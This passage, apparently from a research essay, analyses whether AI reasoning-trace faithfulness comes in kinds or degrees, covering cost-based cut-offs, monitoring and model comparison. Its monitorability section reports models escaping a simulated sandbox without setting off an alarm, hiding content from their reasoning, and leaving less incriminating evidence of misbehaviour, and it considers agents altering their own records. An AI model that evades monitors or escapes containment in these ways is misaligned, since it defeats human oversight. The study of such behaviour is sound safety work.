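Here *g* is the weight on reasoning. Cases would fall into two kinds only if *g* were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Nobody has measured the distribution of anything like *g* across ordinary reasoning traces.

Studies of models' internal workings suggest that models commonly blend different ways of reaching an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models often use memorisation, rules of thumb and step-by-step procedures at the same time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites work in which a shortcut and a step-by-step route run in parallel and converge in the later layers. One route could still dominate almost completely in each trace. This would be more likely if the stronger route suppressed the weaker one, because a small initial advantage would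 then grow.

Barez and colleagues point out that parallel routes also make low step necessity hard to interpret, because a second route can make up for a missing step. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with *k* independent routes, step necessity can be at most 1 ÷ *k*. They infer that GPT-5.4, whose step necessity on film reviews is 0.1 per cent, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible.

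But this formula sets only a maximum on the number of routes. Two routes are enough to reduce step necessity to zero if either can produce the answer alone. The "decorative" group may therefore include both models that ignore their reasoning and models that use it alongside a second route. To tell them apart, an experimenter could first make a model forget the memorised answer, then test whether removing a reasoning step changes the result.

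## Where should a threshold go if there are kinds, and where if there are none?

Anyone who relies on reasoning traces has to decide which ones to trust, even if neither traces nor models fall into types. In practice, they choose a cut-off on some score and flag the traces below it for a check. The right cut-off depends on how likely a trace with that score is to belong to the unfaithful group if faithfulness comes in kinds, and on how much harm such a trace tends to do if it comes in degrees.

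### A cut-off between two groups

Suppose unfaithful traces average 0 on some score and faithful traces average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Trusting an unfaithful trace (a miss) costs five times as much as flagging a faithful one (a false alarm), and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is then worthwhile when

5 × probability that the trace is unfaithful > probability that it is faithful

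The best cut-off is the score at which the two sides are equal, or in other words where the odds that the trace is unfaithful, multiplied by the cost ratio, equal one. Those odds depend on how common unfaithful traces are and on the heights of the two bell curves at that score:

5 × (share unfaithful ÷ share faithful) × (height of unfaithful curve ÷ height of faithful curve) = 1

For these two curves, the ratio of heights at a score of *x* is exp(2 − 2*x*). Solving for *x* gives

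cut-off = 1 + ½ × ln(5 × share unfaithful ÷ share faithful)

The cut-off is 0.71 if 10 per cent of traces are unfaithful and 1.60 if 40 per cent are. The table shows the results of applying each cut-off to 1,000 traces from each population, with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss. The total penalties are calculated from unrounded counts.

| Share unfaithful | Cut-off | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
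|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.71 | 24 | 88 | 208 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 5 | 311 | 338 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 96 | 59 | 539 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 22 | 207 | 316 |

Using the other population's cut-off raises the loss from misclassification by more than 60 per cent in both cases. Differences this large between populations are realistic. In Young's hint test, the share of influenced answers that did not acknowledge the hint ran from about 10 per cent for one model to 60 per cent for another. If those were the shares of unfaithful traces in this example, the best cut-off would range from 0.71 to 2.01. The higher cut-off would flag half of the faithful traces.

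The rule is simpler in terms of probability. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical statistics, derives it for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient:

threshold probability = loss from treating a healthy patient ÷ (that loss + gain from treating a sick one)

With a cost ratio of five, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17 per cent, whatever the population, but this works only if the probabilities are accurate for that population. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested how well a model called Jev detects alignment failures in AI systems. On the median benchmark, Jev scored a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure about 90 per cent of the time, but its average probability typically differed from the true share of failures by 12.5 percentage points. Refitting the cut-off on each benchmark raised the median F1 score, which combines the share of failures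 caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.706 to 0.822. Ten labelled examples were enough to reach 0.793, although refitting did not help on a set of validated labels.

Even if faithful and unfaithful traces are distinct kinds, their scores overlap, so no cut-off will separate them perfectly. In the example, if the groups are the same size and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cut-off is 1, and it misclassifies 16 per cent of traces. If the groups were 1.25 standard deviations apart, the usual minimum for taxometric analysis, the best cut-off would misclassify 27 per cent. Better indicators would reduce the overlap.

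### A cut-off on a continuum

Now suppose there are no groups and faithfulness runs from 0 to 100. Relying on a trace does $20 of harm on average if its faithfulness is 0, and the harm falls steadily to nothing at 100. Having a person check the trace costs $6 and prevents the harm. A check is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds its cost, so the cut-off is where

20 × (1 − faithfulness ÷ 100) = 6

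This puts the cut-off at a faithfulness of 70. If the score has no error, the cut-off does not depend on the population, because the expected harm from a trace at 70 is $6 however many other traces are better or worse. The population affects only how many checks the user pays for.

Real scores contain error, which makes the population matter again. A trace with an unusually low score is probably a little better than it looks, because bad luck is part of the reason it scored so low. The standard correction shrinks each score towards the population's average:

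estimated faithfulness = average + reliability × (score − average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Setting the estimate to 70 gives

cut-off on the score = average + (70 − average) ÷ reliability

Faithfulness scores can be quite unreliable. In *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators rated the faithfulness of reasoning about images, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. If the annotators were equally good and made independent errors, 0.44 is roughly the reliability of one person's rating. The cut-off on the score would then be 57 in a population that averages 80, and 83 in one that averages 60. Averaging four people's ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.76 and bring the two cut-offs to 67 and 73.

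The correction assumes bell curves, and using it this way also assumes that harm falls linearly as faithfulness rises. If harm instead rose sharply below some level of faithfulness, the user would need to know each estimate's uncertainty as well as its average. That level would also be a natural place for a cut-off, even if the traces themselves differed only by degree.

The same rule applies whether there are kinds or only degrees, which is to flag a trace when the expected harm at its score outweighs the downside of acting. The difference is in the curve that connects score to harm. If there are two groups, the curve is S-shaped, because a trace's probability of being unfaithful changes fastest where the groups overlap, while a continuum allows many shapes. Someone with enough records of what happened after people trusted traces could estimate the curve directly and set a threshold without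 settling whether there are kinds. The faithfulness studies described so far do not contain such records.

### The example of blood pressure

Medicine has long used thresholds on continuous measures. *Harnessing the power of genomics in hypertension* (Naderi, Warren and Munroe, 2025) describes a disagreement in the 1950s between two British doctors, Platt and Pickering. Platt thought high blood pressure was a distinct condition caused by a single gene, while Pickering thought it was only the upper end of a continuous distribution. Later studies supported Pickering. The largest genetic study the paper describes found 2,103 separate genetic signals, each typically with a small effect.

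Doctors still need to decide whom to treat, and they have moved the threshold as the evidence has changed. Flacco, Minoia and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, traced it through 32 guidelines. The World Health Organization defined hypertension as 160/95 in 1978 and lowered this to 140/90 in 1993, and the main US guideline moved to 130/80 in 2017. (The two numbers are the pressure during and between heartbeats, in millimetres of mercury.)

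The reasons for each choice do not require a natural break. According to *European Hypertension Guidelines*, European societies keep 140/90 because trials clearly show that treatment helps above that level, even though risk rises continuously from well below it. The *World Heart Federation Roadmap for Hypertension* also keeps 140/90, partly because the US definition would add more patients than poorer countries' health systems could manage. So the burden of acting affects the threshold, as it should under the rule.

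US doctors now also consider the expected harm to each patient. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) recommends drugs for people with blood pressure between 130/80 and 139/89 if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 7.5 per cent. Patients in the same range but at lower risk first try three to six months of lifestyle changes, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025). Similarly, a hospital could reasonably reject a reasoning trace that a film-review site would accept, because a misleading trace could do more harm there than on the review site.

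### The cost of treating a continuum as two groups

A decision requires a threshold, but using it in the analysis too loses information. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* makes this distinction for cancer research, and it applies equally to faithfulness.

The most common form of this mistake is a median split, where a researcher labels the top half of cases "high" and the bottom half "low". If scores follow a bell curve, the top half average 0.80 standard deviations above the median and the bottom half 0.80 below, so the label correlates with the original score at 0.80. The label therefore keeps 64 per cent (0.80 squared) of the variance that the score would explain in anything linearly related to it. If faithfulness scores correlated with accuracy at 0.5, the labels would correlate with it at only 0.4. *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment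 and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples* similarly estimates that a median split amounts to discarding a third of the data.

Uneven splits lose more of the explained variance than even ones. A 70–30 split of traces, like the one Young's judge produced, would keep 58 per cent of it, and a 90–10 split would keep 34 per cent. Splitting also reduces statistical power, and *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions* points out that median splits make results hard to compare across studies, since a score that counts as high in one sample may count as low in another.

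Labels are also unstable near the cut-off. A trace whose true faithfulness is exactly at the cut-off has an even chance of passing each time someone measures it. With a median split, about 14 per cent of all traces would change label on a second measurement if the reliability were 0.9, and about 35 per cent if it were 0.44. Pater (2005), in *The Blood Pressure "Uncertainty Range"*, recommends that doctors treat readings between 130/85 and 160/95 as uncertain and monitor the patient's pressure through the day before making a diagnosis. Researchers could likewise apply another test to a reasoning trace near the cut-off before labelling it.

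### The cost of treating two groups as a continuum

Ignoring real groups also leads to errors. In the earlier example with two groups, where 10 per cent of traces are unfaithful, suppose a researcher assumes that the risk of unfaithfulness changes in a straight line with the score. The best-fitting line gives a trace that scores −1 a 47 per cent chance of being unfaithful, when the true figure is 86 per cent. It also puts the cut-off at 1.30 instead of 0.71, which raises the total loss from 208 to 265.

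Averages can hide groups. If a change in training made half of a model's traces much more faithful and the other half much less faithful, the average might not move. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the change had no effect.

### How faithfulness researchers choose their cut-offs

Researchers usually defend a cut-off by showing that their conclusions hold when it changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* counts a model as favouring an answer once a measure of its internal belief passes 0.3. Varying this cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the average match between traces and activations by less than 0.003 and left the ranking of models the same. Like a similar check by Arcuschin and colleagues, this supports the ranking but does not show which traces a user should distrust, because the right cut-off for that depends on how much harm would come from trusting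 an unfaithful trace or distrusting a faithful one.

A threshold can also look stable because of how the traces were scored. Sousa and colleagues had a language model score traces from nine models for faithfulness, from 0 to 1, and counted a correct answer as a shortcut if its trace scored 0.5 or less. The results barely change between cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.5 is the lower edge of this flat region, not the middle as they describe it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 reduces GLM-4.1-9B's shortcut rate from 45.3 to 0.3 per cent. The rate for a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B falls from 22.2 to 2.9 per cent, so the change reverses which of the two models looks more faithful. The judge tended to give a few round scores, so the flat region reflects how the judge scored and not a gap between kinds of trace.

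The same cut-off can also give different results with a different judge. When Sousa and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.6 as the judge, the fine-tuned Qwen model's shortcut rate at a cut-off of 0.5 rose from 22.2 to 46.6 per cent. The two judges ranked the models similarly, but a user who adopted that cut-off would reject about twice as many of the Qwen model's correct answers with GPT-5.6 as with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

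Basu and Chakraborty measured how much a model's attention to its reasoning depends on the sentences being in order. They count a difference of at least 7 percentage points as a sign that the model is reading the content, because they say there is "a natural break in the distribution" there. But the 15 differences they publish include 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the widest gap is between 15 and 19. For step necessity, they use 20 per cent to define their modes of reasoning, but in a figure they call 30 per cent the faithfulness threshold. MiniMax-M2.5's score on school arithmetic, 28.4 per cent, falls between the two.

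Some detectors learn a threshold from labelled examples. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares the structure of a written trace with that of the model's internal processing, flags traces where the mismatch exceeds a threshold from a validation set, and reports accuracy and F1. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and F1 doesn't account for how bad each error is for the user either. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which studies models that choose between acting automatically and asking for review, calls a threshold that maximises F1 "wrong by construction" wherever a wrong action is worse than a review. In one test, that threshold let models act on 97.2 per cent of items without review.

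Fitting the threshold to minimise loss is better, but it can fail when one error is much worse than the other. When a wrong action was counted as 100 times as bad as a review, the fitted threshold for one model depended on a handful of errors, and its loss on new data was 0.90 per item. The threshold calculated directly from the ratio of losses had a loss of 0.59 per item.

Some related work does consider costs. Zhao and colleagues found that they could delete the lower-scoring half of a model's reasoning steps with little loss of accuracy, while deleting 70 per cent shortened the reasoning further but lost some accuracy. They then trained a model on traces with half the steps removed, which shortened its reasoning on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and left accuracy unchanged at 88 per cent. A developer who knew the price of a token and of a wrong answer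 could use such results to choose how much to delete, without having to classify any step as decorative.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) comes closest to the rule derived above, although it concerns mistaken steps, not unfaithful ones. When a monitor flags a step, a tag in the text prompts the model to reconsider, which can rescue a wrong derivation or disrupt a sound one. The paper calculates how often the monitor must be right for flagging to do more good than harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, active reconsideration disrupted 22.8 per cent of sound derivations, so at least 58.9 per cent of flags had to be correct. The paper's lowest break-even figure is 20.5 per cent, which it describes as optimistic. A single cut-off would therefore not suit every model, even if they all had the same share of mistaken steps.

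### What to report

A study that only relates faithfulness to another variable doesn't need a cut-off. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, for example, reports correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 between unfaithful answers and uncertainty across models and sets of questions. A median split would have made most of these correlations look weaker.

A study that uses a cut-off should publish every trace's score along with its label, so that others can apply a different cut-off. It should also state the cut-off, the reason for it and the share of traces below it. "We needed two groups of similar size" is a legitimate reason as long as nobody later treats the cut-off as a boundary between kinds. If the cut-off is for deciding which traces to trust, the reason should include the assumed harm from a miss and from a false alarm.

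Readers will have different costs, so results at other cut-offs are useful too. Medical researchers present these with a decision curve, which plots the net benefit of a test against the threshold probability *p*:

net benefit = true positives ÷ all cases − (false positives ÷ all cases) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The last term converts false alarms into the same units as correct detections. In the example where 10 per cent of traces are unfaithful and the cut-off is 0.71, the detector catches 76 unfaithful traces in 1,000 and raises 88 false alarms. With *p* at one sixth, the net benefit is 0.076 − 0.088 × 0.2 = 0.058, which is as good as catching 58 unfaithful traces in 1,000 with no false alarms. The net benefit would be 0 if the detector flagged nothing and −0.08 if it flagged every trace.

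*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* plots such curves for thresholds from 5 to 50 per cent and compares each classifier with treating everyone and treating no one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5 per cent means a miss is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, while 50 per cent means the two are equally bad. If a faithfulness detector had a curve over that range, a hospital and a film-review site could each find the result that matches how bad a miss is for them relative to a false alarm. Each would have to recalculate the curve if its share of unfaithful traces differed from the share in the data used to plot it.

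## What does the answer change for monitoring reasoning?

The hospital and the film-review site both want to know whether to trust an answer. Developers also read reasoning traces to catch AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) doing something they shouldn't. A trace that reveals the misbehaviour can help with this even if it doesn't fully explain how the model made its decision.

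### Monitorability and faithfulness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as a matter of degree, namely how well an observer can work out what a system is up to and whether its developers would approve. The evidence can include actions and outputs as well as reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures it as

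monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that a monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of well-behaved runs that it does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of misbehaving runs and 5 per cent of well-behaved ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging every run scores 0, and flagging half of them at random scores 0.25.

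The paper holds that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness. An experimenter can check whether an agent deleted a file, but nobody can observe everything that produced an answer. The 2024 essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that some faithfulness tests reward the wrong behaviour. In its example, an experimenter takes control of a person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. "French" is the true answer, but a dependence measure would count it as unfaithful because it doesn't follow from the forced statement. The essay concludes that traces leave things out, as human explanations do, but are still well worth reading.

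A trace can predict an action while hiding the main reason for it. A model that screens loan applications might write about an applicant's income and then reject the application mainly because of the applicant's postcode. A monitor that looked only for rejections would catch every one but miss the postcode's influence. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while its reasoning reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the trace would try to fix the wrong fault.

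Both sides are right about different uses. Detection is enough for someone who only needs to block a harmful action, but someone who wants to correct its cause, or to predict what the model will do in a new situation, needs to know why the model acted. Whether faithfulness is a matter of kinds or of degree also matters less for detection. Whether an agent deleted a file is usually a yes-or-no fact, so a monitor can have a clear target even if faithfulness is a continuum.

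### What a flag means

Suppose a detector targets unfaithfulness itself, and 1,000 out of 10,000 traces are unfaithful. If the detector catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it raises 800 + 450 = 1,250 flags, of which 64 per cent are correct. Among the 8,750 traces it does not flag, 200 are unfaithful, or about 2 per cent.

If there is a taxon, these figures are facts about the detector and the traces, and a flagged trace has a 64 per cent chance of belonging to the unfaithful group. That chance depends heavily on the base rate. If only 100 of the 10,000 traces were unfaithful, the same detector would flag 575 traces, and 14 per cent of those flags would be correct.

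If there is no taxon, someone has chosen to call the lowest tenth of a continuum "unfaithful". If faithfulness follows a bell curve and the detector is a noisy measure of it, the detector's score has to correlate with faithfulness at about 0.92 to match the figures above. The detector raises the same 1,250 flags wherever the cutoff for "unfaithful" is set, but the share of those flags that are correct depends on the cutoff.

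| Traces called unfaithful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 37% |
| Lowest 10% | 64% |
| Lowest 20% | 90% |

Most of the errors are also small. With the line at the lowest tenth, about three-quarters of the false alarms and nine-tenths of the misses are within half a standard deviation of it. Most of the 450 false alarms are therefore traces only slightly better than those the detector was supposed to catch. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, a flag means that a trace is probably low on the scale, and a developer would learn more from the estimated score.

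### Policies for kinds, degrees and mixtures

If reasoning traces are either faithful or unfaithful, the natural policy is to find the unfaithful ones and set them aside, but if faithfulness is a matter of degree, the natural policy is to discount every trace according to how much it tends to leave out.

Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of having misbehaved before anyone reads its trace, and that well-behaved agents always write clean traces. A clean trace lowers that chance to 0.2 per cent if traces reveal misbehaviour 90 per cent of the time, to 1 per cent if they reveal it half the time, and to only 1.8 per cent if they reveal it a tenth of the time.

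Now suppose that half of all traces always reveal misbehaviour and the other half never do. A clean trace still lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, just as it would if every trace had a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. The distinction between the two kinds matters here only if the developer can tell them apart. With a perfect detector, a clean trace of the revealing kind would lower the chance to zero, and a clean trace of the silent kind would leave it at 2 per cent. The developer could then assign every reviewer to the silent traces.

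Such a detector may be hard to build from the text alone. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* asked three language-model judges to name the type of fault from the traces, without the activations. The judges agreed closely with one another, but they put 82 per cent of the cases they inspected in a different category from the one the activations suggested.

If models fell into distinct groups according to whether they use their reasoning, a developer could test a model once, certify that it does, and trust its traces from then on. However, several models changed groups when the task or the wording of the prompt changed, which is evidence against this policy. A certificate would have to name the task and the version of the model.

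If faithfulness is a matter of degree, reviewers should prioritise traces by expected harm. A trace with a 1 per cent chance of concealing a million-dollar loss deserves attention before one with a 60 per cent chance of concealing a $500 loss. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that suits this approach. It starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and a human response. Such a system can give more serious cases more scrutiny without anyone deciding whether they form a distinct kind.

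If faithfulness differs sharply between tasks but gradually within them, that would favour monitoring rules that depend on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, which covers nine models and seven sets of questions, offers some support for this pattern. The average match between trace and activations ranges from 0.27 to 0.78 across sets of questions, but only from 0.50 to 0.73 across models. On ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, no model scores above 0.37, far below any model's score on the graduate-level science questions. A developer could reasonably rely on traces for the science questions and look for other evidence on the puzzles.

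Under such a rule, the developer might have to distrust traces on the tasks where reasoning helps most, because reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where the match was worst (a correlation of −0.42, due largely to the planning puzzles). The nine models also split into two groups on the knowledge questions in MMLU-Pro, so a rule for those questions would have to specify the model as well as the task.

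### Monitorability in late 2026

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and AISI described reading a model's reasoning as "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI have since reported, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

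A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can solve harder problems without written working has less need to put its reasoning where a monitor can read it.

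In a second test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they would leave content out in ordinary use.

A third test measured how often models escaped from a weakly protected simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, so the result raises a concern about monitoring in general but is not evidence that reasoning traces have become less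 informative.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, assessed monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without a chain of thought, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

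Reassuring results about one generation of models may not hold for the next. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Eight months later, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could instead make models better at controlling it.

Developers' own tests also suggest that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore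 working on monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Reasoning traces remain useful for now. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in system logs. In one case at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, although stopping the run took another two and a half hours. But this record probably makes monitors look more effective than they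 are, since an incident that left no evidence would be less likely to appear in it.

None of these results shows that monitorability comes in kinds. The increase from six minutes to 40 is fewer than three doublings, and a smooth trend could produce it if the newer model was far enough along. The ability to predict text, which Wang, Low and colleagues identify as the driver in pretraining, also improves by degrees. A change of architecture is a better candidate for a sudden switch, because a developer either makes it or doesn't.

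### Pass marks

Even if monitorability is a matter of degree, a developer has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model. Wang, Low and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases", where a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If the argument relies on a monitorability score, somebody has to decide how high the score must be, and a model that reaches it can still produce unfaithful traces. As with a cut-off for single traces, the choice depends on the harm an undetected failure could do, but here it also depends on what other safeguards are in place.

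Some proposals set conditions for the monitor instead of the traces. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test six claims about the companies' monitors. One is that the monitors cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally. This is close to a pass-or-fail condition, because an evaluator can list the settings and look for gaps. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment. No monitor catches everything, so evaluators would have to restate this claim as a detection rate for cases of a given severity and decide what rate is good enough.

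A rule could also compare each model with the one before it. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI capabilities should not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. A release rule based on this principle might require a new model to be no harder to monitor than the last. Such a rule works with differences of degree and needs no fixed pass mark, but it would be demanding, and GPT-6 Astra would fail it on OpenAI's own figures.

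### Would anyone notice a decline?

Suppose a developer tests each new model on 500 cases of known misbehaviour, and the current model's traces reveal 90 per cent of them. If the figure falls by 4 percentage points with each release, no model will fail a pass mark of 70 per cent until the sixth new one, which scores 66. A developer who tracks the trend can detect the decline by the second release. The first drop is about two standard errors, which could be chance, but the total drop after the second release is nearly four.

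A sudden fall from 90 to 50 per cent would be obvious under either policy at the next test. But a sudden switch may affect only one type of task. If the 500 cases cover 20 types equally, and the traces for one type go from revealing 90 per cent of cases to 10 per cent, the overall score falls by just 4 points. The model still passes easily, and the trend looks no worse than after one step of the gradual decline. A developer with a separate rule for each task type would see revealed cases of that type drop from about 22 out of 25 to two or three.

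A detector that sorts traces into kinds also gives early warning, because it flags more traces when more are unfaithful. In the example with 10,000 traces, an increase in the unfaithful share from 10 to 12 per cent would raise the count from 1,250 to 1,400, far more than chance would produce if the traces were independent. This works only if the new unfaithful traces resemble the old ones. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with its distilled counterpart. The main type of mismatch, in which a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer, fell from 57.6 to 37.4 per cent of all mismatches, while confident contradictions between the activations and the trace rose from 7.1 to 28.9 per cent. A detector built for the main type could miss many of these contradictions.

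AISI's earlier report *Loss of Oversight* (2026) recommends measuring shifts in the properties that oversight depends on, which is the right policy if the decline is gradual. These measurements depend on accurate records. Rein argues that developers should treat the systems that store and display traces as critical to security, because an agent that could alter its own record could hide a decline.

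## How should models be compared on faithfulness?

People compare models on faithfulness to track a decline from one release to the next and to choose which developer's model to use. Published comparisons usually give each model a single percentage, such as the share of followed hints that its traces acknowledge, but two models with the same percentage can behave very differently.

### Two models that both score 70 per cent

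Suppose model A has a 70 per cent chance of acknowledging a hint on every prompt. Model B always acknowledges it on 70 per cent of prompts and never does on the other 30 per cent. An experimenter who samples only one trace per prompt can't tell these two patterns apart.

The difference is obvious with five traces per prompt. A is silent in all five on only 0.24 per cent of prompts (0.3⁵), and B on 30 per cent. Users should therefore treat the two models differently. Rerunning A several times on a doubtful prompt will almost always reveal the hint. Rerunning B doesn't help, but users can learn which prompts it is silent on and look for other evidence there.

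The general method splits the variance of the yes-or-no results into two parts:

total variance = variance between prompts + variance within prompts

The first part is the variance across prompts of *p*, the probability that a prompt produces an acknowledgement, and the second is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models, but all of A's variance is within prompts and all of B's is between them. Sampling one trace per prompt reveals only the total. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

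With *R* traces per prompt, a researcher can estimate both parts from *s*, the share of each prompt's traces that acknowledge the hint:

variance within prompts = average of *s*(1 − *s*) × *R* ÷ (*R* − 1)

variance between prompts = variance of *s* − (variance within prompts ÷ *R*)

The subtraction removes differences due to chance. With five traces per prompt, A's shares have a variance of about 0.042 even though every prompt has the same probability. Subtracting 0.21 ÷ 5 = 0.042 leaves zero, as it should.

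Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied these formulas to programming problems. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, under two prompts. Depending on the model, 59 to 95 per cent of the variance was between problems, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of problems, so the models were more like B than A. Faithfulness may behave differently. The share of variance between problems also depends on the temperature, which was 0.3. At a temperature of zero, even A would give much the same result every time and look like B.

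Two or three runs per prompt were enough to estimate the split, but the split alone does not distinguish kinds from a continuum. If a model scores 70 per cent and half its variance is between prompts, it could be that 54 per cent of prompts always produce an acknowledgement and the rest do so 35 per cent of the time, or that the probabilities vary smoothly across prompts. With *k* runs per prompt, only the first *k* moments of the distribution of probabilities (its average, variance, skewness and so on) can be determined, so finding the distribution's shape takes more runs per prompt than estimating its variance.

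The split also determines how precise a score is:

variance of a model's score = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts ÷ *R*) ÷ number of prompts

With 100 prompts and five traces each, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for A's score and 4.6 for B's, which is no better than B would get with one trace per prompt. Treating B's 500 traces as independent would wrongly give 2.0 points for B as well. When Zhou and colleagues accounted for this dependence between traces, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

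### A cut-off can reverse a ranking

With graded scores, the choice of cut-off can also change which model ranks as more faithful. Suppose two models' trace scores each follow a bell curve, on a scale with no upper limit. Model C's scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and model D's average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the cut-off for a faithful trace is 0.6, 98 per cent of C's traces pass and 77 per cent of D's. If it is 0.8, 2 per cent of C's traces pass and 40 per cent of D's. The models tie at a cut-off of about 0.68, which 63 per cent of each model's traces pass.

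Which ranking is right depends on how harm varies with the score. If only traces below 0.5 do harm, C is much safer, because almost none of its traces score that low, while 11 per cent of D's do. If harm falls linearly as the score rises, only the average matters, and D is better.

A researcher can check whether a ranking depends on the cut-off by plotting the share of each model's traces that score above every possible cut-off. If one model's curve is higher throughout, no choice of cut-off can reverse the order. If each model's scores follow a bell curve, the plotted curves never cross when the spreads are equal and always cross once when they differ, although the crossing may be too far out to matter in practice.

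### Does a score mean the same thing for each model?

Comparing scores also assumes measurement invariance, which means that an indicator relates to the latent variable in the same way in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, treats this as a necessary condition for valid comparisons and defines it as

distribution of scores, given the latent variable and the group = distribution of scores, given the latent variable

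For faithfulness, this means that once we know how faithful a trace is, knowing which model wrote it should not help us predict its score.

Differences in writing style could easily violate this condition. Suppose model E writes "the professor's view settles it for me", and model F, which reasons in short notes, writes "prof → B". A judge may pass the first trace and fail the second, though both models deferred to the professor and wrote that in their traces.

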